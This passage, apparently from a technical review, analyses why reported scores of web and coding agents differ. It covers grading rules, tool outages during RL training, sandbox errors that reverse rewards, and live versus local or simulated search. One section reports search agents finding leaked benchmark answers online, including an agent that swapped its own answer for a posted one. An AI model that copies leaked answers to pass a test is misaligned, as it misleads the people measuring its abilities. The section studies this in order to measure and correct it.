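*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original test. It revised WebVoyager's tasks and rules, and Operator scored 68.6%, 18 points below the figure OpenAI reported. The revised test has 535 tasks, so sampling error is only about 2 points and cannot explain the difference. Several of the researchers work at Emergence AI, which develops the competing Agent-E.

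In both comparisons, much more than the date changed:

| Possible cause | Self-reported WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web | OpenAI's 87% and the 68.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Different tasks on many more sites; agents told not to use Google Search | Revised tasks, with easy ones replaced; agents must use the named site |
| Grading | One person for Agent-E, partly automatic for Browser Use, unknown for Operator; at least two people on the new test | Unknown for OpenAI; two people per task on the new test |
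| Dates | Runs in different months; testers updated expired dates in their own ways | Runs in different months; a script now sets dates relative to the day of the test |
| Site blocking | The new test leaves out sites protected by CAPTCHAs | A person may solve CAPTCHAs for the agent on the new test |
| Handling of failures | Agent-E's developers counted CAPTCHAs and outages as failures; the other two do not say | Retries only for outside faults on the new test; OpenAI's rule is unknown |

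Of the possible reasons for conflicting scores, differences between tasks have the strongest evidence. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that writes one Google query and opens a returned link to look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. The agent was the same and people graded both sets, so the 29-point difference comes mainly from the tasks. Many WebVoyager tasks require hardly any use of the website. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% ask for static or well-known facts, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres.

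Grading probably explains part of the gap for Browser Use. Its developers used an automatic grader, then had people review only the attempts it marked as failed or unknown, which corrects false failures but not false passes. If an agent really solves 60 of 100 tasks and the grader is wrong 20% of the time, it will pass 48 of the 60 successes and 8 of the 40 failures. Human review then recovers the 12 missed successes but leaves the 8 false passes, so the reported score is 68%. When Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's grading method to Browser Use's attempts on Online-Mind2Web, with GPT-4o as the grader, it agreed with people only 71% of the time, partly because the method relies on the agent's final answer, which can describe things the agent never did. Online-Mind2Web's leaderboard rules now exclude the final answer from automatic grading. Grading by a language model can't explain the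 45-point gap for Agent-E, however, because a person graded its WebVoyager attempts.

Removing tasks had a smaller effect. Browser Use's developers left out 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judge that many were only difficult. If the agent had failed all 55, its score would have been 81% instead of 89%. Skyvern made tasks easier by rewriting them, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. OpenAI also removed tasks, but did not say how many. The score depends on which tasks are removed, because Operator's success in the revised test ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. Leaving out Booking.com alone would raise its overall score from 68.6% to about 71%.

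Replacing the easy tasks can account for at most 15 of the 18 points. Even if Operator had solved every easy task in the original and failed every replacement, its score would have fallen only from 87% to 72%, still above 68.6%. The rest must come from other changes, such as the requirement to use the named site, stricter grading, or changes to Operator itself, which OpenAI could have updated between the two tests.

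Blocked sites probably don't explain the low scores, because both new tests included steps to limit the effect of blocking. If anything, those steps should have raised the scores. Location may have mattered more. ESPN, for example, shows or hides some sports depending on where the visitor is. Agent-E's developers ran it from India, and most of the other developers did not disclose a location.

Changes to live websites clearly reduced the supply of usable tasks. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, published in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference steps. Scores on the unfiltered tasks would have partly reflected the age of the collection. But Xue and colleagues filtered those tasks out, so those tasks do not explain the low scores on Online-Mind2Web. Measuring how changing sites affect agents would require running an unchanged agent on the same tasks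 at two dates, with the same grading. Neither comparison met these conditions, so no particular share of the 18 points, or of the larger gaps, can be attributed to live tools.

### Scoring rules and unreported failures

Two testers can also get different scores from identical rollouts if they count failures differently. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and testing agents to see what each does when a model, sandbox or grader fails. None reports the number of failed or skipped rollouts next to the headline score. One repository handles failures in two ways, so there are 51 cases in total. In 31, the code drops failed rollouts without a visible count. In 11 it includes them in the score, and in nine it records them somewhere less prominent.

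Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, an outage ruins ten attempts, and the agent solves 45 of the rest. A program that counts the ten as failures reports 45%, and one that drops them reports 45 out of 90, or 50%. The second figure is a good estimate of the agent's ability only if the outage hit tasks at random. If harder tasks need more tool calls and so are more likely to be interrupted, dropping the ruined attempts makes the test easier. A reader who sees only the two scores could mistake the 5-point gap for a difference between two agents.

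The gap between two published results on SWE-bench Verified also depends on how missing repairs are counted. SWE-agent and Agentless, both based on the same version of GPT-4o, submitted no repair for 50 and 4 of the 500 tasks respectively. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if the missing repairs count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out.

Masters and colleagues also rescored other stored outputs without rerunning any agents. On τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, scores changed by up to 16.9 points depending on whether the grader checked the final state of the database or the tool calls that led to it, and the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed. The largest difference, 20.9 points, came from MLE-Bench, where the same Kaggle submissions scored 34.2% if beating the median competitor was enough and 13.3% if only a gold medal counted. This gap shows why a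 score needs a definition, but it isn't evidence of an error, because the two standards are openly different. On HumanEval and GPQA, which involve single answers instead of long rollouts, changing the scoring code moved the results by a point or less.

The same choices affect training. If the program that calculates the reward crashes, the Verifiers library gives the rollout a reward of zero, while the TRL library treats the reward as missing before it calculates the group's advantages. The same crash therefore penalises the agent in Verifiers but not in TRL.

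Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each score. It would contain the full record of every rollout, including the task, the agent's actions, the tool results, the timing and any failures. It would also give the exact scoring rule and list everything the score leaves out. If parts of the record must stay private, the card would list those parts and the reasons. They have released 21 example cards and the software for producing such cards.

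With such a record, someone could recalculate an old score under a new rule, or count how many attempts hit an outage, without calling the live tools again. Either would have narrowed the possible causes of the WebVoyager gaps. A card cannot show what the agent would have done if the tools had returned something else, and it does not stop researchers from choosing which runs to publish.

### Benchmark answers posted online

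Changes on the web can also raise scores. Once someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers, an agent with a search tool can find the answers and copy them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, call this search-time contamination. Unlike contamination of the training data, it can affect a model trained before the benchmark existed.

Researchers tested three Perplexity search agents in May and June 2025 and checked whether they retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, with the benchmark's name in the address. The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, about 1% from SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 2% to 4% from GPQA, a science test. In one logged case, an agent compared its own answer with the posted one and chose the posted one.

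Questions with leaked answers might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is only about half a point. Leaks on other sites may add to this, since the test looked only for Hugging Face pages with recognisable names. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. That drop is harder to interpret, because newer pages include legitimate information as well as copied answers, and the date filter can miss pages.

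The amount of contamination depends on the search tool and the date. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Han and colleagues also asked for several copies to be removed, so a later test of the same agents might find fewer leaks, or more if new copies have been posted.

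Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and checked whether the text it retrieved contained the answers. The agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. On another set, MedQA, its provisional answers were correct 8% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 90% of the time one turn later. Retrieving an address that looked like a benchmark page did not reliably help, as accuracy on such questions was higher in four of the sets and lower in two.

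Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address appeared. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points to its score. It may have gained the rest because the questions with suspicious addresses were easier.

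Frequent leaks do not always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so leaked answers had little room to raise its score. The same number of leaks could raise the score much more on a benchmark where the model can answer few questions without search.

Anthropic corrected published scores for this reason. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered the model's single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. For the multi-agent version, an improved detector flagged 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight of them. The score therefore fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, much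 less than if all 11 answers had been marked wrong.

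## What unstable tools do to training runs

When a tool goes down during reinforcement learning, the training program may update the model on the failed rollouts before anyone notices. Trainers can return to an earlier checkpoint, but they first have to work out when the outage began. A controlled experiment has tested how many tool failures training can tolerate, and reports on larger training runs describe the effects of real failures.

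### Injecting tool failures during training

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that fits the user's budget and preferences. The tools read a local database, so they are normally reliable. During training, the researchers gave every tool call a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable, which they varied from 0% to 10% across runs while keeping everything else the same. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO for five passes through 1,000 queries, with eight rollouts of each. They then tested the trained agents with working tools, so that any difference reflected what the agents had learned.

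Failure rates of up to 5% changed the agents' final success rate only slightly. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and erratically, and it scored clearly lower on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent failures left too few successful rollouts to learn from.

The example rollouts the model imitated before reinforcement learning averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, about 38% of rollouts would meet at least one failure if 5% of calls failed, and about 62% would if 10% failed. If every failure had ruined its rollout, training at the 5% rate would have lost more than a third of its successes. But the agent could often recover, because a repeated call had a 95% chance of working. The result therefore applies to errors that the agent can see and work around.

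The small changes at 5% or below may be chance, since two training runs with the same settings also end with different scores. The final test used working tools, so it didn't measure whether practice with failures made the agents better at handling them. KAT-Coder's developers expect such a benefit. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, they deliberately train the model with missing packages, temporary command failures and truncated outputs so that it learns to keep diagnosing a problem after the first error.

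The experiment also leaves out results that change silently, which far outnumbered demonstrably broken calls when Kamiński and colleagues tested live servers. An agent might plan carefully around an outdated hotel price and exceed the budget, and the training update would then discourage sound planning. A model that can tolerate error messages in 5% of its calls may not tolerate silent changes in as many.

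### Search outages during DR Tulu's training

A real outage usually hits many rollouts at once. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu with Google searches bought through Serper, and they ran out of credits several times. Every search then returned an error until they refilled the account. Rewards fell and outputs became shorter, while tool calls rose because the model kept retrying the failed searches.

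The model still improved over the whole run. The checkpoint at step 1,900 was significantly better than the one at step 1,000, which came just before a credit outage. Shao and colleagues conclude that their training is "somewhat robust" to tool errors and leave the degree of robustness to future work.

The comparison shows that the outage did not stop the model from learning, but not whether the outage slowed learning. Testing that would require a second run from step 1,000 with working searches. The model also had many steps with working tools between the two checkpoints, and it could use a separate search for scientific papers.

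The reward may have helped too. DR Tulu writes long answers, which a language model grades against several criteria. Eight answers written without web search can still differ in quality, so their scores give some training signal, whereas eight failures under a success-or-failure reward give none. But that signal favours whatever works best without web search, so an agent could learn to rely on memory, and a long enough outage might make that habit hard to undo.

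The outages also make the reward curve harder to interpret. A dip may mean the model has become worse or the account is empty. The reward jumped sharply around step 2,000, after a restart. Someone who saw only the curve could mistake any of these changes for an effect of the training method.

### The cost and speed of live search

Rate limits slowed DR Tulu's training throughout. The final run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours for 4,000 steps, or roughly 25 minutes per step. Adding computing power did not make it faster, because the rollouts were waiting for outside services. After 650 steps, Shao and colleagues switched off the part of the reward that checked citations, partly because its many API calls greatly slowed training. They turned it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because the citations had become worse.

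*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) reports these costs for a shorter run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 128 tasks per step, with eight rollouts per task. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. At the paper's price of $1 per 1,000 calls, that is about 350,000 searches, or about seven per rollout. This averages four to six calls per second, but rollouts that start together also tend to search together. The paper warns that such bursts can exceed rate limits or make outside services fail.

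They use these costs to argue for training without live tools, which the next section examines. But computing probably cost more than the searches. The run used 64 GPUs, so 50 steps would have taken 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, that would have cost three to five times as much as the search fees. Search fees do grow with the length of the run. Zhou and colleagues estimate that two other search agents, WebExplorer and DeepDive, cost at least $2,918 and $4,300 in search calls. Those estimates assume 15 searches per task and exclude all exploratory runs.

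Slow tools can also change what the agent learns. Zhou and colleagues stopped any task after ten minutes and marked it as failed. Suppose searching and reading a page together take 20 seconds. An agent that does this 15 times waits five minutes. If the services slow down and this takes 40 seconds, the same agent reaches the limit from waiting alone, while an agent that searches five times still finishes. Training would then favour fewer searches, the same bias that random errors can cause.

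### How Tongyi DeepResearch protects its tools

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* warns that slow, failed or inconsistent tool calls would contaminate the training data and make it nearly impossible to tell a weak agent from an unstable tool. To keep these failures away from the agent, the system routes every call through a management layer between the agent and its five tools, which search the web, open pages, run Python code, search Google Scholar and read files.

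The report lists the safeguards without saying in which order they act, but a search could pass through them as follows:

1. The layer looks for a stored result from an earlier identical call. If it finds one, it returns that result and the outside service receives no request.
2. If there is no stored result, the call waits until the layer can send it without exceeding a set number of queries per second. This replaces refusals with delays.
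3. The layer sends the call and starts a timer. If no answer arrives in time, it stops waiting and tries again.
4. If the main service keeps failing, the layer sends the query to a backup, such as a second search API.
5. If a less important function still fails, the layer continues with reduced service instead of ending the rollout.

The safeguards work against different kinds of failure. If a service fails on 5% of calls at random, two retries reduce the failure rate to about 0.01%. During a complete outage, every retry fails and adds traffic. When DR Tulu's credits ran out, retries would not have helped, but a backup paid for through another account would have.

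The report calls the result a "deterministic and stable interface". It is more stable, but deterministic only for calls with a stored result. What any other call returns depends on the day and on which service answers. A backup search service has its own index and ranking, so switching to it changes the tool. In the GAIA test by Soni and colleagues, the same agent scored 7 points higher with one search service than with another. If the main service fails after five of the eight rollouts in a group have searched, the other three will work from different evidence, and GRPO will treat any resulting difference in reward as a difference in skill.

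An unnoticed switch to a backup service may be harder to correct than an ordinary error, because a training program can mask a rollout that ended in an error, but a rollout that used the backup looks normal. Trainers can limit the problem by recording which service answered each call and by moving a whole group of rollouts to the backup together. The report's account of these safeguards doesn't include failure rates or how often the backup took over, so their effect on training remains unknown.

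### Sandbox failures that become false rewards

Coding agents mostly work in sandboxes that the trainer controls, yet failures there can be as damaging as those of a search service. When KAT-Coder's training crashed or improved slowly, its developers first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. A later audit traced many of the problems to the sandbox:

| Problem | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
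|---|---|---|
| Rollouts invalid because of timeouts | 6–7% | under 1% |
| Samples with a wrong verdict from the checking program | 6–7% | under 1% |
| All sandbox errors | about 16% | under 2% |

The timeouts came from nearly full disks. Each task needs a container image, which is a file that holds the task's software. Training downloads many large images at once. At peak times the disks were about 95% full, so the system was almost constantly deleting old files to make room. This sometimes slowed the sandboxes so much that rollouts timed out. The developers began deleting images early if the images were unlikely to be needed again, and disk use fell to about 60%.

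The wrong verdicts came from settings that the framework applied when it started a sandbox. Some overrode the system's own settings, so the checking program read the wrong values and in effect reversed the reward. Unlike a timeout, a reversed reward leaves no visible error, so masking cannot remove it unless someone checks the verdict independently.

Reversed rewards do the most harm on hard tasks. If 6.5% of rewards flip at random and the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, most rewards are still correct and good strategies keep most of their advantage. If the agent succeeds in only 2%, about 1.9% of attempts are successes with a correct reward, while 6.4% are failures scored as successes. More than three-quarters of the apparent successes are then false, so the model mostly learns from bad solutions. This calculation assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions, but the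 developers do not report whether they are.

After the repairs, training collapses became about ten times rarer. This is strong practical evidence that the sandbox mattered, but it comes from a comparison over time while a new model was being developed, not from a controlled experiment. It also conflicts less with Wu and colleagues' findings than it seems to. In TravelPlanner, more than a third of rollouts could meet an error without much harm, but the errors were visible and the grading stayed correct. In KAT-Coder's sandbox, a single fault could leave the next 40 or so tool results empty or reverse the reward.

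*SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training agents to repair software, deals with a simpler failure, where containers sometimes fail to start because of faulty hardware or storage. It masks the affected tasks, leaving them out of both the reward calculation and the update. Masking is fairly safe when a container fails to start, because the agent has not yet acted and cannot have caused the failure. But the same category also includes environment crashes, some of which the agent may have caused.

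### Flaky tests

A correct repair can also earn no reward because of a flaky test, which can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing resources and dependency installation among the things that affect tests and builds. Other tests reject correct work every time, so rerunning them would not reveal the fault. The paper cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, are broken, partly because of such tests.

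The usual reward rule increases the effect of flaky tests. SWE-Master and KAT-Coder both give full credit for a repair only if it passes every required test. If a task has 50 tests and each has a 0.2% chance of failing at random, a correct repair fails about 10% of the time, even though no single test would look unreliable.

Trainers can filter out flaky tasks before training starts. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) presents a training method that compares the outcome of an agent's action with that of an alternative, so a test that passes or fails at random would distort the comparison. Its filter runs each candidate task three times and removes those with inconsistent results, which eliminated 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks. KAT-Coder's developers accept a new environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests run and their results are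 the same each time.

Running each task three times will miss many of the less flaky ones. A task that wrongly fails 10% of the time gives the same result in all three runs about 73% of the time, so the filter would usually keep it. So the true share of flaky tasks among the SWE-Gym candidates is probably higher than 6.8%. The filter also runs before training, when the machines may be less busy. A test that fails only under heavy load could pass all three times and then fail during training, when thousands of rollouts are sharing the machines.

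### How closely two training runs agree

To compare training methods, researchers need to know how much results vary when the same method runs twice. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give a rare estimate in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of eight task sources, keeping all other settings the same. Average scores across three coding and command-line benchmarks ranged from 14.1% for the worst source to 21.7% for the best, a difference of 7.6 points. They estimate that near-identical training runs vary by 2.0 points, and conclude that the choice of source matters.

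How strongly the numbers support this depends on what the 2.0 points measure. If they are a standard deviation, the best and worst of eight equally good sources would differ by 5.7 points on average, and by 7.6 or more about one time in eight by chance. If they are the gap between the best and worst of three runs, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 points, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be several times higher.

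Most of the range comes from one source, a set of short programming exercises called pymethods2test, which led the second-best source by 4.3 points. The other seven are within 3.3 points of each other, and five of those are within 1.1. Repeating the training could easily change their order.

Part of the 2.0 points comes from testing rather than training. Raoof and colleagues ran each benchmark three times, and their published standard errors imply an uncertainty of 0.8 to 0.9 points in each model's average. Two tests of the same trained model would typically differ by about a point. Running each benchmark more times would reduce this part of the variation, but reducing the rest requires more training runs.

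Tool stability may also have affected which source performed best. Raoof and colleagues describe pymethods2test as highly reproducible because all its tasks use the same environment and none depends on GitHub links that could go stale. They attribute its success mainly to what the model learned from the tasks, such as exploring the code and then submitting a compact solution. Fewer broken environments could also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

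Replicate runs take a lot of compute. The main run took 46 hours on 24 GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use for test runs would require 16 training runs per method, or nearly 18,000 GPU-hours, to detect a 2-point difference reliably.

These runs used sandboxes. With live search, results and outages would also differ between repetitions, so the variation for an agent like DR Tulu may be more than 2.0 points. Measuring it would be much harder. Three runs of DR Tulu's length would take 81,000 GPU-hours. Running them one after another would take seven months, during which the web would change. Running them at the same time would avoid most of that drift, but on one search account they would share the rate limit that already held back a single run.

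## Training on the live web compared with training on a frozen or simulated one

Several groups train search agents on fixed document collections or on search results that a language model generates, because live search makes training slow, costly and prone to outages. Others argue that an agent must train on the live web to work well there. Most published comparisons are between finished agents that differ in much more than their search tools.

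### Three ways to answer a query

Suppose an agent in training has to name the author of the Gemma Doyle Trilogy and searches for the title. With live search, the harness sends the query to a service such as Serper, and the agent can open any page that Google currently lists for it.

A local index lets an agent search a collection of documents stored on the trainer's own machines. A program converts each document in advance into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. It then converts each query the same way and returns the documents with the closest vectors. The same query normally returns the same documents, but a search can't return pages outside the collection. Search-R1, an agent that many papers use for comparison, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia during training. Other collections contain millions of saved web pages, or pages about an invented world.

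In simulated search, a language model reads the query and writes the results that a search engine might return. ZeroSearch trained agents this way. The simulator can respond to any query, and the trainer can instruct it to make the results more or less helpful. Simulation also avoids the search company's outages and rate limits. However, the simulator may get facts wrong, such as who wrote a novel, and it is not necessarily deterministic, since it may respond differently when the agent repeats a query.

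### DeepResearcher and the case for live training

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on a fixed collection teaches an agent to expect that the answer is always there. On the real web, information may be missing, outdated or surrounded by irrelevant material, and sites may block the agent. They used GRPO with live search to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from four public sets. Each step involved 4,096 rollouts of up to ten tool calls, so they spread the requests over 50 servers and retried failures. Searches repeated within a set period, such as seven days, returned stored results, so the training was not entirely live.

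DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the live web, scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained on fixed collections, and its paper calls real-world training "a fundamental requirement" for robust research skills. The 7.2-point lead was over R1-Searcher on Bamboogle, where DeepResearcher answered 91 of 125 questions correctly and R1-Searcher answered 82. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five. The agents' search access also differed, since R1-Searcher's harness restricted every query to English Wikipedia while DeepResearcher could use any site, and some Bamboogle questions need other sources.

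DeepResearcher's lead over Search-R1 on the same questions was larger, at 15.2 points, but Search-R1 used a local Wikipedia index in the test. Zheng and colleagues also tested Search-o1, which relies on prompting and had no search training. It scored 38.4% with the local index and 53.6% with web search, also a difference of 15.2 points. The difference in search tools could therefore account for the whole gap between DeepResearcher and Search-R1.

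### A larger comparison of finished agents

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, used 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, with four attempts at each. All the agents had about 7 billion parameters:

| Agent | Search during training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulated | 18.8% |
| R1-Searcher | Local Wikipedia | 40.8% |
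| Search-R1 | Local Wikipedia | 50.9% |
| DeepResearcher | Live | 56.6% |
| ASearcher | Live | 57.6% |
| Wan and colleagues, first version | Live | 61.4% |
| WebSailor | Live | 66.8% |
| Wan and colleagues, final version | Live | 71.1% |

Every live-trained agent beat every other agent, and with this many attempts the gaps are too large to be sampling error. Wan and colleagues conclude that live search during training substantially improves performance. But the agents come from different groups, which used different training questions, algorithms and starting models. Training length ranged from 34 steps for DeepResearcher to 320 for the first version of Wan and colleagues' agent.

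Their own results show how much such choices matter. Between the first and final versions, they kept live search but changed the reward, the learning algorithm, the training questions and the handling of malformed tool calls. The score rose by 9.7 points, more than the 5.8-point gap between Search-R1, the best agent trained without live search, and DeepResearcher, the weakest trained with it.

ZeroSearch's very low score may partly reflect the harness, because a model trained to expect one format for tool calls and results can do badly in a harness that uses another. ZeroSearch scored 13.8% on HotpotQA and 17.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in this test, but *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.1% and 41.6% for the released model. The two studies used different question samples and graders, but Wan and colleagues had removed flawed questions, which should have raised the score.

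The *SearchGym* tests also included two releases of Search-R1 that were trained on the same Wikipedia index with different reinforcement learning algorithms. One averaged 52.6% over seven question sets and the other 39.7%. This 12.9-point difference between agents trained with the same search tool is more than twice the gap between Search-R1 and DeepResearcher.

### Changing only the search tool

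Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled comparison, in *ProMMSearchAgent*. Their agent answers questions about pictures, such as which landmark a photograph shows, and can search by image or by text. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass through 6,549 questions. One searched a local index of Wikipedia from 2025, and the other searched Google through Serper. Everything else was the same, including the image search, which used stored results for both.

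The local copy averaged 48.83% on five benchmarks, and the live copy averaged 1.88 points more. Each figure comes from a single training run. Raoof and colleagues estimated that near-identical runs vary by 2.0 points, though on different tasks. If 2.0 points is also the standard deviation here, the 95% interval for the advantage of live training is about −4 to +7 points.

Yan and colleagues also report that local training was 13 times faster, but this refers only to the time spent on tool calls, which fell by about 93 minutes, from 6,018 seconds to 457. They do not give the total length of either run, but the whole run must have sped up by a smaller factor, because the model's own computing takes the same time either way.

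Trainers could use the saved time for more training. The full version of the agent, which trained on the local index for two passes, averaged about 53%, roughly 2 points more than the live copy after one pass. A second live pass might have helped as much, but it would have added another 100 minutes of tool calls.

The researchers attribute part of this success to an unusual reward. Before training, they had the model attempt each question eight times without tools. If every attempt failed, the agent later earned credit for searching on that question, even when the local index did not contain the answer. In principle, this gives GRPO something to learn from even when every answer is wrong. But a locally trained agent averaged 52.6% without this credit, almost the same as the 52.8% with it. The credit mainly stopped the agent from searching on nearly every question. Local training therefore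 seems to work with an ordinary reward too.

In a separate test, Yan and colleagues took 246 questions on which the agent had searched by text, kept its queries, and changed only the results it received. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the local index. The more direct explanation is that Google found better evidence for the same queries, though Yan and colleagues present the result as proof that the agent had learned to search in a way that does not depend on the engine. Using live search during the test raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on these questions, while using it during training added less than 2 points overall.

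### Training on invented pages

Zhang and colleagues built SearchGym's world from about 3,600 invented people, places and organisations. Each has its own page, and about 41,000 questions require the agent to follow links between them. To ensure that an agent can discover a link, the program runs 15 searches for it and keeps the link only if at least five return the right page. Every question is then answerable, and the model cannot know any answer from memory because the entities are invented. Generating the pages and questions cost $50, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that one live training run costs over $500 in search fees.

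They tested the trained agent with live search on 103 questions from GAIA and the 100 questions of xbench-DeepSearch, another research benchmark. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded:

| Agent | Search during training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, local release | Local index | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| ASearcher, web release | Live | 38.8% | 32.0% |
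| SearchGym | Local, mostly invented pages | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| SearchGym without page opening | Local, mostly invented pages | 35.9% | 45.0% |

SearchGym's agent outscored the live-trained ASearcher by four questions on GAIA and 17 on xbench-DeepSearch. It clearly learned skills that work on the real web, but the comparison does not show that training on invented pages caused its lead. ASearcher trained on different questions and hardly ever opened a page, while SearchGym's agent opened about one per question. Without the ability to open pages, SearchGym's agent fell behind ASearcher on GAIA. SearchGym's agent also spent its last 200 training steps on public benchmark questions and real Wikipedia pages.

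The two releases of ASearcher allow a closer comparison because they share a developer and a starting model. The live-trained release solved 13 more questions than the local one on GAIA and 11 fewer on xbench-DeepSearch, for a total of 72 against 70. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the two were also trained on the same questions for the same number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the questions usually paired with fixed collections are unreliable. A language model they used to check Search-R1's training data flagged 20.6% of the questions, most often because the answer changes over time. For example, the stored answer for how many conference championships the University of Georgia has won is 13, but the current answer is 16. This is a good reason to replace the questions but a weak argument against a frozen collection, because a 2018 copy of Wikipedia is more likely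 than the live web to agree with an answer from the same period. Zheng and colleagues, who trained on the live web, had to remove time-sensitive questions first.

### Training on a saved copy of the web

In *LiteResearcher*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) saved about 32 million real web pages from more than a million sites instead of inventing them. A language model wrote questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles. For each question, the researchers searched the live web and stored the pages they found. They deleted the original article so that the agent would have to find the answer elsewhere.

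A 4-billion-parameter model then made 73.2 million tool calls to this collection during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for these calls, though this leaves out the cost of gathering the pages. A search took 0.15 seconds locally instead of 1.5 on a live service, and fetching a page took 0.17 seconds instead of 7.9. Run one at a time, the calls would have taken about nine years on live services and a little over four months locally, but hundreds ran at once, so the actual delays were much shorter in both cases.

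With live search, the agent solved 71.3% of GAIA's text questions after reinforcement learning on saved pages, up from 55.6% before, so the training carried over well. Some of the skill it had before reinforcement learning may have come indirectly from the live web, because it first learned by imitating rollouts from Tongyi DeepResearch, which trained with live tools.

Li and colleagues also conclude that local training matches or exceeds live training. Their agent, LiteResearcher, beat AgentCPM-Explore, a live-trained model of the same size, on all eight benchmarks. Without a memory feature that summarises earlier steps, however, LiteResearcher scored lower than AgentCPM-Explore on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp. On GAIA, LiteResearcher led by 7.4 points. But when Li and colleagues added their own synthetic questions to the training set, without changing the search tool,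 its GAIA score rose by 8.1 points. Better training questions could therefore explain the entire GAIA lead.

### A simulator that withholds the answer

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that an agent trained on simulated search did better than one trained on live search. The simulator, a language model trained on records of agents using real tools, does not reproduce a real search engine well. On a test that scores simulated tool results against real ones, the larger version got 37.8 out of 100 for search and 68.5 for software engineering.

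For search training, the team avoided this weakness by building 1,000 fictional worlds instead of imitating the real web. Each world is based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One database ranks smartphones on sale in 2029, with real brands and invented models. The simulator writes search results and pages that agree with the database. Because the worlds are fictional, the agent cannot answer from memory, and what it reads is unlikely to give it false beliefs about the real world.

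The team tested both agents on WideSearch, which asks an agent to fill in tables with information from the web. The score, F1 by item, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it found. These are the results over the first 60 steps of training, with approximate numbers of calls per rollout:

| | Before training | After live training | After simulated training |
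|---|---|---|---|
| F1 by item | 34.0% | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| Searches | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pages opened | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The two agents differ in how often they open pages because of how the team set up the simulator. Its instructions require snippets to "tease information without fully answering", and to mix relevant results with background material. An agent that read only the snippets could not complete the table, so training rewarded opening pages. Google's snippets often contain the fact the agent needs, so the live-trained agent learned to skip opening pages. Reading whole pages probably helped on WideSearch because a long table needs many details that snippets leave out. For a question with a one-word answer, it might only add time.

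The result shows that a trainer can use a simulator to teach a chosen habit, but not that simulated search is better in general. The two agents must have trained on different questions, because no live search engine can answer questions about an invented world. A trainer could also create the same incentive with live search by hiding or shortening the real snippets, but the team did not test this.

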